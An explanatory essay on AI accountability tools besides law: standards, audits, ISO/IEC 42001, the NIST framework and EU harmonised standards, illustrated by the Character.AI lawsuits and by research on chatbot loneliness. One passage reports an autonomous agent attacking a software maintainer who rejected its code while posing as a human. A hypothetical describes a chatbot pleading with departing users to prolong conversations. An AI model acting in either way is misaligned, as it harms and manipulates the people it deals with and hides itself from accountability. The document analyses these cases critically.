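# AI governance beyond regulation: standards, audits, oversight bodies and accountability for harms that are hard to define

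## What does it take to hold an AI company accountable, and which tools besides law can do it?

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and habits people use to steer how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Legislation is the best-known part, but much of the rest is private or voluntary. Engineers write technical standards, outside firms audit companies, boards review company decisions, developers publish safety promises, and insurers choose which risks to cover. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, use "soft law" as a broad name for these tools, which lack the binding force of a statute or treaty but still influence how people deploy AI.

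Accountability tools are easiest to use when everyone agrees what harm they should prevent. With AI, people often dispute the harm, fail to foresee it, cannot measure it, or find it spread so thinly across users that no individual has a complaint. Such an effect is an *undefined harm*, one that nobody can specify in advance.

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as they would to a friend, a partner or a character from fiction. Suppose a company releases one, and some of the teenagers who use it come to depend on it. Who could hold the company accountable for that?

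Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. In October 2024 a mother sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the order treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The mother could therefore use product-liability law to challenge the app's missing age checks.

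Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of the court dockets on an app company's website, reports that the parties settled without a jury hearing the case, on terms that are not on the docket, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the suit for good in October 2026. Moen also reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Meanwhile, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, had sent a letter urging more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month later, in January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files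 for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The assets for sale included users' conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of this data, and that the bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. The states counted chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced on 2 December that it had found a buyer at over $32 million and said that no accounts of under-18 users would go with the platform. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

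The company faced questions from judges, state officials and reporters, settled with families and went bankrupt. Nobody with the authority to do so ever decided whether the chatbot had done what the families alleged.

### Accountability as a relationship

"Accountability" is often used loosely. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010), a professor of public administration, cites a survey of US congressional bills from 2001 to 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had the word in their titles, and most hardly used it again. Bovens separates two meanings. As a virtue, accountability is a quality of the actor, close to a sense of responsibility. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement in which somebody else can call the actor to account after the fact. The second meaning is the one that matters for the chatbot case, because a company might have the virtue and still answer to no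 one.

Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist, can question the actor and judge what it did. The actor may then face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information, even if no one imposes one. The consequence can be a fine or just bad publicity, and it need not come from the forum itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to force a change.

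In practice, holding an AI company accountable takes four things: a *criterion* to judge it by, *evidence* of what it did and what followed, an *independent judgement*, and a *consequence*. This list is a working shorthand for Bovens's seven conditions, with independence added. Bovens doesn't require independence, since he also counts an employee's superior as a forum. The duty to explain and the right to ask questions both fall under evidence, because in practice they serve to give the forum the facts.

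*Assembling Accountability*, Data & Society's study of algorithmic impact assessments, concludes that voluntary audits and transparency pledges fall short of accountability when the people who design and run a system also review it, because the actor and the forum it answers to are then the same. Bovens is more permissive and allows that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, with voluntary audits as the example. A company that volunteers for an audit can still face a real forum if the findings go to an outsider who can act on them.

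The Florida suit met about half of the four elements of accountability. The judge's order set a criterion for defective design but not for harmful conversation. The company held the chat histories. The families settled before the court ruled on the merits, so the company faced a consequence although the court had made no finding against it.

Transparency is only one part of accountability. Publishing safety tests gives others evidence to scrutinise, but does not by itself oblige any particular body to do so. Responsibility is closer to accountability in the sense of a virtue. In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and called its measures more conservative than those of its peers. The decision may well have been responsible, but the company was judging a measure it had chosen itself.

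Legal liability means the law can make someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Bovens calls accountability to courts the least ambiguous type, because judges work from detailed statutes and precedents. This also makes it narrow, since courts can act only on conduct that fits a claim the law recognises. The parties can also settle a case for money without explaining publicly what happened.

Finding the actor can be as hard as finding the forum. In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to say whose it was. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The problem also arises between companies. In Florida, Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in the company behind it and selling that company services did not make Google an accomplice.

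Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, list three more barriers from earlier research: firms blame a bug, blame a convenient scapegoat, or take a system's benefits while disclaiming its harms. They also argue that accountability is impossible in some arrangements because nobody in them is capable of answering for the harm. Their example is an agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. It used a human identity, and its operator could not be identified. A company with a registered address is easier to hold accountable. The study draws on 15 papers, 27 interviews and this single case, so it can show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

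### The tools

A *technical standard* is a published specification, usually from a standards organisation, that products or organisations can follow. Wallach and colleagues mention work by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, on age-appropriate digital services and on machines that imitate empathy, both relevant to companion chatbots. Management-system standards cover how an organisation identifies and handles risks, not what its product does. *Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Its reliability depends on the certifier, so many certifiers seek *accreditation*, formal recognition that they are competent and impartial.

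An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might run several hundred scripted conversations in which a user hints at self-harm, and count how often the chatbot suggests getting help. The result is evidence, but someone else still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

An *audit* goes further, because the auditor assesses an AI system's behaviour, the company's procedures, or both against stated criteria and gives an opinion. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between external and internal auditors. External auditors are less exposed to pressure from inside the company, but they can often see only a model's outputs, since companies guard training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see all of that and can step in before release, but the company pays their salaries.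 Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue for internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny.

An *impact assessment* is a documented study of a system's likely effects, usually made before anyone uses it. Data & Society gives an example from city planning. In 2016 the council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large building project, and commissioned a consultancy to estimate its effect on the city's budget. The developer was the actor and the council was the forum, with the power to refuse the permit. Without a body that has this kind of power, an impact assessment is a forecast that no one has to act on.

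An *oversight body* is a standing group, inside or outside a company, that reviews the company's decisions. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to do or not do something, such as to test each model before release. An *incident investigation* reconstructs what happened and why after something has gone wrong. *Insurance* is a contract under which an insurer covers specified losses in return for a premium. The insurer can charge a risky company more, demand safeguards or refuse cover. But it is concerned with the claims it may have to pay, and harms that never lead to a claim cost it nothing.

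The table shows what each tool can supply by itself, before anyone combines it with another tool or with a law.

| Tool | Criterion | Evidence | Independent judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Yes | No | No | No |
| Certification | Taken from a standard | Some | Yes, if the certifier is impartial | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Evaluation | No | Yes | No | No |
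| Audit | Taken from elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if the auditor is external | No |
| Impact assessment | No | Yes, as a forecast | Only with outside assessors | No |
| Oversight body | Sometimes, in its charter | What the company hands over | Yes, if members do not depend on the company | Only if the company has agreed to obey |
| Voluntary commitment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident investigation | No | Yes | Yes, if the investigators are outsiders | No |
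| Insurance | Yes, in the policy terms | Some, from the applicant | Yes, about the insurer's own risk | Higher price or no cover |

The last column has the most gaps because six of the nine tools carry no consequence of their own. An auditor's bad opinion hurts a chatbot company only if a customer, investor, insurer or regulator acts on it, much as the audit office relies on parliament to act on its findings.

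### Where these tools meet the law

Legislators often require one of these tools and leave other people to work out what it contains. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required environmental impact assessments for certain projects. Data & Society recounts that later litigation, legislation and scholarship established what counts as an "impact", which now ranges from chemical pollution to traffic and damage to archaeological sites. The EU's data-protection law also requires companies to assess the risks of handling personal data. Raji and colleagues note that US federal law requires medical device manufacturers to keep "design controls", documented procedures that allow the development process to be audited.

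Private rules can also acquire legal force. Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard for age-appropriate design, but once a school district writes it into a purchase contract, the district can sue a supplier that ignores it. A company's own promises can also be used against it. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, a lawyer Giella interviewed said the attorneys general see a conflict between the sale and the company's statements that it would not sell users' personal information. Governments, too, sometimes start with non-binding texts. Wallach and colleagues argue that such soft law lets governments try out a commitment before they formalise it, and they point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no legal force when states adopted it.

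### Why not rely on law alone?

The usual reasons for using tools besides law are speed, expertise and reach. Wallach and colleagues argue that governments are moving too slowly towards binding international rules, and that standards, codes and certification can start before a treaty exists. Data & Society reports a common complaint that algorithmic systems are too complex for lawmakers to understand, let alone regulate well. An impact assessment avoids part of this problem because specialists can describe a system's effects and say who is responsible for them without the science being written into a statute. A chatbot can also have users in a hundred countries, while a national law mostly applies only within its own country. Many states lack the means to examine the AI products they might adopt, and Wallach and colleagues suggest that an international body could tell them which products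 had already passed testing and certification elsewhere.

One objection to these tools is that no one can compel a company to comply. It can decline an audit, ignore a standard or drop a promise that becomes expensive. Even supporters grant much of this. Wallach and colleagues say that a treaty would be preferable and acknowledge that some states dismiss soft law as weak. They think that only one of the five components in their plan for international AI governance requires a treaty, the one with powers of enforcement. They also worry that civil society has little part in writing standards, which gives companies a large say over the criteria that others will use to judge them.

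Defenders of tools besides law can argue that behaviour can change without compulsion. Bovens observes that ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people even though they cannot impose formal sanctions, and that officials who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies in advance. But these examples come from public administration, where agencies and ministers depend on parliaments and voters. A private company may lose very little by ignoring a critic if the customers, investors and insurers it depends on also ignore that critic.

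## Why can some harms from AI not be defined in advance?

In the Florida suit against Character.AI, the judge could start from a death. Many effects of AI are much harder for a forum to judge because they are unforeseen, disputed, spread thinly over many people, or impossible to measure or trace to a cause. One effect can pose several of these problems at once, but the problems need different remedies. For example, research can uncover a harm that nobody has noticed, but it does much less to resolve a disagreement about a known one.

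### Harms nobody foresaw

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people and firms rely on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

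Loneliness among people who use AI for work may be a modern example. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also reported more in-person contact. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot.

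Zhao and colleagues point out that the opposite guess was just as reasonable before the study, since an assistant that saves time leaves more of it for friends. Their result is still tentative. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though estimates corrected for this were similar. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and it found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

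Delay also makes this kind of evidence harder to get. Researchers can learn what a technology does by giving it to people who don't have it, but Zhao and colleagues note that such people are becoming scarce. This is one reason to take AI away from existing users instead.

Software may be easier to control once it is widely used than Collingridge's dilemma implies, because a company can change a chatbot for all its users with one update. Character.AI did something like this in 2025, when it ended open-ended conversations for under-18s four years after its founding. But a late change does nothing about whatever happened to users before it.

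### Harms people disagree about

People can also see an effect clearly and disagree about whether it is a harm. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that competent speakers will endlessly dispute the proper use of some words, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". Each word expresses approval and covers several qualities that people can rank differently. Two people may both use the word "democratic" correctly, agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts, and still disagree about how democratic the country is, because one cares more about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities.

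The word "safe" can work in the same way. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, examine a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, used it to search a set of arrest photographs for members of Congress. The system wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set too low a confidence threshold, the level of certainty the software must reach before it reports a match. Amazon recommends a higher threshold for high-risk tasks.

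Part of this disagreement is about facts, and someone could check them by rerunning the search at the recommended threshold and counting the errors. But the count would not settle who is responsible when a police force ignores the recommendation. Both sides wanted people to be protected, but as Dobbe and colleagues read the dispute, Amazon judged the system by what it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by whether it protected members of the public, who had no part in those agreements.

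### Harms spread over many people

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests and separates three types, using biased facial recognition as an example. A person whom the police stop because of a false match suffers *individual harm*. If the system often makes this mistake with people of colour, the sum of their injuries is a *collective harm*. *Societal harm* is a setback to an interest that everyone shares. In this example, everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people the system never scans.

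Harm from AI can be diffuse in two ways. It can consist of many small losses, as it would if AI assistants made millions of people very slightly lonelier. It can also damage something people share. Smuha's example is the use of personal data to manipulate voters, which affects the election for everyone, including voters who never saw a targeted message.

It is debatable whether societal harm is more than the sum of harms to individuals, since each voter also has a personal interest in a fair election. Either way, diffuse harms are hard to challenge in practice because EU law relies heavily on individuals to contest what harms them. The people directly affected may have lost too little to bother, and everyone else usually has no right to complain.

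Harm may also result from conduct that is lawful at every step. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

### Harms nobody can measure or trace

Some harms, such as a decline in the rule of law, have a widely accepted name but no obvious unit of measurement. Smuha discusses officials who use AI to help decide welfare claims or detect tax fraud. An official who has a long backlog and lacks the knowledge to question the software may simply approve what it suggests. Few people would defend a system in which nobody can answer for the legality of such decisions, but it is hard to say how much the rule of law has declined in such an office, or when the decline becomes serious.

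Other harms are measurable but difficult to trace. Psychologists have several questionnaires for loneliness, and the choice between them can change the apparent cause, so a company and its critics could cite opposing results from the same study. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection.

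### Is "safe" too vague to define?

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) claims that "safe" is vague in the philosophical sense, meaning that it has no clear boundary, and that mathematics alone cannot supply one. The traditional illustration is a heap of sand. If you remove one grain at a time, eventually there is no heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. Dependence on a chatbot is similar. A teenager who talks to one for ten minutes a week is not dependent on it, and one who talks to it for nine hours a day and has stopped seeing friends probably is, but no particular minute marks the change.

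Philosophers explain this kind of vagueness in at least three ways, and each suggests a different task for governance.

*Epistemicism* holds that there is an exact boundary but we do not know where it lies. If so, enough studies of teenage users would reveal how much use amounts to dependence. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with preference learning, a technique in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do. They object that some behaviour is hard to observe, and that observing it may amount to surveillance. Usage logs also cannot show whether a teenager who opens a companion chatbot every night enjoys it or is unable to stop.

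According to *semantic indeterminism*, a word is only as exact as a community of speakers has agreed to make it. Two ancient Greek cities could have drawn the line for "heap" in different places without either being wrong. On this view, the task is to agree on terms. Doctors, parents and companies might settle on a working definition of dependence, and everyone could judge products by it. Dobbe and colleagues see this approach in research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many definitions and tools for reducing bias. They object that it postpones the dispute, because designers or the people affected still have to choose between the definitions.

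*Ontic incomparabilism* is the position that no fact about the world favours one boundary for harm over another, however much we learn. It is linked to the idea that human values have no common measure. On this view, the comfort a lonely teenager gets from a chatbot tonight and the friendships the same teenager may fail to make next year both have value, but there is no common scale for weighing them. Neither more data nor a better definition would provide one. People would have to deliberate about what matters more in the case at hand and take responsibility for the choice.

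Dobbe and colleagues pair this last view with refusal, the outright rejection of a system, but they doubt that refusal alone leads to anything better. They recommend deliberation whichever account of vagueness is right, with ways for the people affected to give feedback and dissent. Their title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when neither option is better, the two are not equal, and the choice may still matter a great deal.

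The match between philosophical positions on vagueness and research programmes is loose. Someone can believe in an exact boundary for "heap" and still think preference learning is hopeless. Dobbe and colleagues also ask for too much when they say that every AI system needs a consensus definition of what it means for that system to be safe. People who would never agree on a definition can agree that a chatbot must not encourage a child to commit suicide. Vagueness causes trouble near the boundary, but a standard or an audit can still deal with the clear cases.

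The argument is stronger as a point about who decides. Suppose a company programs its chatbot to suggest a break after two hours. If no fact about dependence makes two hours the right point, the company has chosen how to weigh its users' enjoyment against their other interests. The choice may be a good one, but the company cannot defend the number as a purely technical finding, and the users and their parents had no say in it.

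### Young people who use AI as a friend

A recent survey shows how these problems combine. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026 (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, 2026). A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

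Among the people who answered the survey, those with an AI friend were more likely to feel lonely. The survey is less reliable on how common AI friends are, because in 14 of the 16 countries Gallup used online samples that were not random. The figure of one third may therefore not hold for young people in general. A fund belonging to Pinterest, a social media company with an interest in how people see online life, also supported the study.

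The survey doesn't establish that AI friends make anyone lonely. The researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship changes people's social lives, or other circumstances explain the link. Home life could be one of those circumstances. Respondents with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those in the opposite situation. A teenager who feels unsafe at home could easily be both lonelier and more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

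Following the same people over time should help, and *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with users of Character.AI, surveying 1,182 of them and reaching 439 again after about a year. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. In the statistical model, less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people who had less company may have turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

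An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, however, describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as well as human interaction did. Zhang and colleagues class that study as short-term. Both findings could be correct if a conversation makes someone feel better that night but a year of such conversations leaves less time for friends. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues isolates a cause, but its participants mostly used AI for work, so it cannot settle the question about companions. The psychological consequences of AI companionship are still "hotly contested", as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) described them.

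Researchers have been testing for years whether companion apps isolate their users. They foresaw this possible harm, and the main obstacle is tracing its cause. Any harm may also be diffuse. If AI friendship had an effect about as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, no parent or doctor could detect it in a single teenager, but it could still matter a great deal across a third of a generation.

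People also disagree about whether a given effect is a harm. A young person may be a little lonelier and still value an AI friend, even though hardly anyone thinks loneliness is good. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Someone has to judge how much weight those ratings deserve, because more survey data would not settle the question.

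### Hasn't the law always managed with open terms?

Courts have long worked with terms that nobody defined in advance, and a lawyer might expect "safe" to work the same way for AI. The law of negligence requires "reasonable care", but no statute lists every way of being careless. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said that she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who consume its products. It did not need a rule about that specific hazard. Judges apply such terms to one case after another, and companies learn from the decisions what they are required to do.

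Some harms don't need to be defined in advance. When people disagree about what counts as careless, a judge or jury has the authority to decide, and the parties have to accept the result even if the philosophical dispute continues. Open terms such as "careless" can also cover many harms that nobody predicted, like the snail in a bottle of ginger beer in Donoghue v Stevenson. They don't cover every such harm, because negligence law generally limits liability to kinds of harm that a reasonable company could have foreseen.

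The objection is much weaker for harms that are diffuse or hard to trace. Courts give open terms their meaning by deciding cases, and a negligence case normally needs an identifiable injured person, a cause and a past event. In Donoghue v Stevenson, the injured person was Donoghue, the alleged cause was a bottle from Stevenson's factory, and the event took place in a Paisley café in 1928.

A young person who wanted to sue over the kind of loneliness that Gallup recorded could face three obstacles that Smuha describes. Someone who doesn't know how a system works may not notice the harm or be able to prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. The loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). The user may also have consented to the practice in return for some personal benefit, although other people also bear the consequences (the egocentrism problem).

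Proving the cause would be even harder. An experiment like that of Zhao and colleagues compares the averages of two groups, so it cannot show that any particular participant would have been less lonely without AI. The young person may also have used social media and chatbots from several companies. There may be no single harmful event, only months of conversations. Smuha notes that societal harm in particular tends to appear late and to result from the accumulated acts of many people and organisations.

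The law offers partial solutions. Class actions let people combine small claims, but they must still show an injury and a cause. Courts accept statistical evidence about medicines and toxic chemicals, but some US courts look for at least a doubling of risk, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness is far smaller than that. Public officials can sometimes sue before an injured person comes forward, as Kentucky did against Character.AI.

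Smuha would go further and borrow from environmental law, which also deals with slow, cumulative damage to something people share. EU environmental law requires impact assessments in which the public can take part, and an independent agency publishes information on the state of the environment. Members of the public can also challenge certain official decisions without showing that they personally suffered harm. Similar arrangements for AI would remove the need for an injured person to bring the challenge, but they would not by themselves provide a way to measure the harm. Smuha accepts that an oil spill or polluted air is much easier to monitor than damage to the rule of law, and suggests breaking such abstract interests into more concrete parts to assess one at a time.

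## What can a technical standard require when the harm is left undefined?

Smuha advises breaking an abstract interest into concrete parts, and engineers do something similar when they write a technical standard. How much they need to know about the harm depends on the kind of standard.

A *design standard* prescribes a part or a step. For a companion chatbot, it might require a particular method of checking ages, or a reminder to take a break after two hours. A *performance standard* prescribes a result and lets the company choose the method. It might require the chatbot to mention a helpline in at least 99 of 100 test conversations in which a user hints at suicide. A *management standard* prescribes a process in which the company looks for ways its product could hurt people, decides what to do about each, keeps records and checks whether its measures work.

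Writing a performance standard requires naming the harm and finding a way to measure it. Writing a design standard also requires a good idea of what causes the harm, or the required part may do nothing. A management standard can leave all of this to the company. It is therefore the easiest of the three to write for an undefined harm, and perhaps also the easiest to satisfy without preventing anything.

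### The case for regulating how companies plan

Government rules divide in the same way. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort them by whether they intervene in a firm's planning, its actions or its output. A rule about output works only if the regulator can observe it. A rule about actions works best if one method suits most firms. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management rules, which govern planning, can be effective where outputs are hard to monitor and firms differ a lot. Firms usually know more than the regulator about their own hazards, are more likely to accept rules they wrote themselves, and can experiment.

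Food safety is one example. Inspectors in American meat plants used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry firms to analyse their own production instead. Each firm draws a flow chart, lists what could go wrong at every stage, and finds the points where it can control a hazard. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and plans what to do if a reading falls outside the limit. A plant that cooks chicken might choose the oven as a control point, set a minimum temperature and log the readings. The regulations give examples of hazards and responses but let the firm choose the limits.

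AI seems to meet both conditions. Its effects are often hard to monitor, as the research on loneliness shows, and a company that screens job applicants has little in common with one that sells companionship to teenagers. Hadfield and Clark (2026) add in *Regulatory Markets* that the engineers behind a large language model cannot anticipate and test everything people will do with it. A regulator would find this even harder. A standard for companion apps alone could be more specific about design, because the firms it covers would be less varied.

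But the analogy with food is limited, because everyone agrees that salmonella is bad and a laboratory can find it. Government inspectors can take their own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules however good its plan was. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a regulation as given, so their argument covers harms that are difficult to observe, not harms that people disagree about. When the harm is in dispute, a company that writes its own plan also largely decides what the plan is for.

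Evidence that management rules work has the same limitation. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) found that manufacturing plants cut their toxic releases more in US states that required them to plan for pollution prevention. Bennear could make this comparison because federal law requires these plants to report their releases. Companies that run chatbots have no comparable duty to report how many of their users have become dependent.

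### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. The maker of a companion app, for example, might want to be certified against it.

The company first sets the *scope* of its management system, which can cover everything the company does or only some products or departments, and the certificate states that scope. The company could get a certificate that covers a chatbot it sells to banks but not its app for teenagers. A parent who saw the certifier's logo on the company's website would have to read the scope statement to learn that the app was left out.

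The company then carries out a *risk assessment*. It sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, identifies its risks, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and compares the results with the criteria. It must also consider what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The standard therefore makes the company think about diffuse harms but lets it decide how much harm is acceptable.

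The company *chooses controls* to deal with the risks. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving people outside the company a way to report bad effects. The company compares its own measures with this list and can leave a control out if it writes down why.

The company carries out an *internal audit* at planned intervals to check whether its staff follow the standard and the company's own rules. Senior managers review the findings, and the company must correct whatever does not conform.

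Outside review begins only at this stage. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so the company hires a certification body, whose auditors read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

National bodies such as UKAS in Britain can *accredit* certifiers, and since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Accreditation is optional, however, so two certificates with the same wording can reflect very different amounts of checking.

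Suppose the company lists emotional dependence among its risks. Its staff read the research, find it contradictory and rate the risk as moderate. They set the acceptable threshold at 5% of users spending more than four hours a day on the app, and they choose a break reminder as the control. The monthly figure stays at about 4%. Meanwhile, the chatbot pleads with users who try to say goodbye, because pleading makes conversations longer. Many people would call this manipulation, particularly if the user is 16. The certifier's auditors find a risk assessment, a threshold, a control and a year of figures below the threshold, so the company gets its certificate.

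A diligent auditor might still object if the company's own policy forbids manipulation, or if the assessment ignored the goodbye messages, since the standard requires the company to consider effects on users. But if the company considered the messages and accepted the risk under its own criteria, the auditor has little to object to. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distinguish conformity assessments, which test whether a system complies with a specification, from audits by researchers and civil society, which try to prevent or uncover harm. A journalist who tested how the chatbot responds to goodbyes would be doing the second kind of work.

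The certificate still has some value in this example, because to get it the company had to record that it knew about the messages, what it expected them to do to users and who accepted the risk. An attorney general who later sued could demand those records. Of the four elements of accountability, ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps with evidence. It also supplies a criterion for judging the company's process, but none for judging the harm.

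### The NIST framework and its revision

The closest American equivalent is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a free, voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It has four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility and set policy), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect), *measure* (assess the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). NIST offers no certificate, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, much as ISO does.

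The framework does have two features that help with undefined harms. It names harms to society, such as damage to democratic participation, alongside harms to individuals. It also advises organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. A chatbot company that took this advice could not leave a risk out of its records just because no metric existed. It would have to write something like "we do not know how to tell whether our app weakens friendships". A critic could use that admission to challenge the company, but the company does not have to publish it.

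NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company could still put misinformation on its own list of risks then, because the framework leaves the list open, but it would have one less prompt to do so. When people dispute whether something is a harm at all, such prompts may be most of what a voluntary framework contributes.

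Other recent work at NIST also leaves more of the choices to the organisation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored evaluations can fit a product better, but outsiders will find it harder to compare results if every company designs its own.

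### Standards with legal force in the EU

Standards have more legal weight in the European Union. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act of 2024 does the same for *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or police use in investigations. For example, it requires their providers to manage risks and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't give a figure.

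CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first asked them for AI standards in 2023, before legislators had adopted the act, and amended the request in 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a *harmonised standard*. A provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities start by assuming that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

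Providers may show compliance without following the standard. But European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho points out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following it can be the only way in practice. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, and the letter opened an inquiry into how the Commission supervises AI standards.

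The standards were due by August 2025, but in April CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would probably last into 2026 (Kroet, 2025). In February, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

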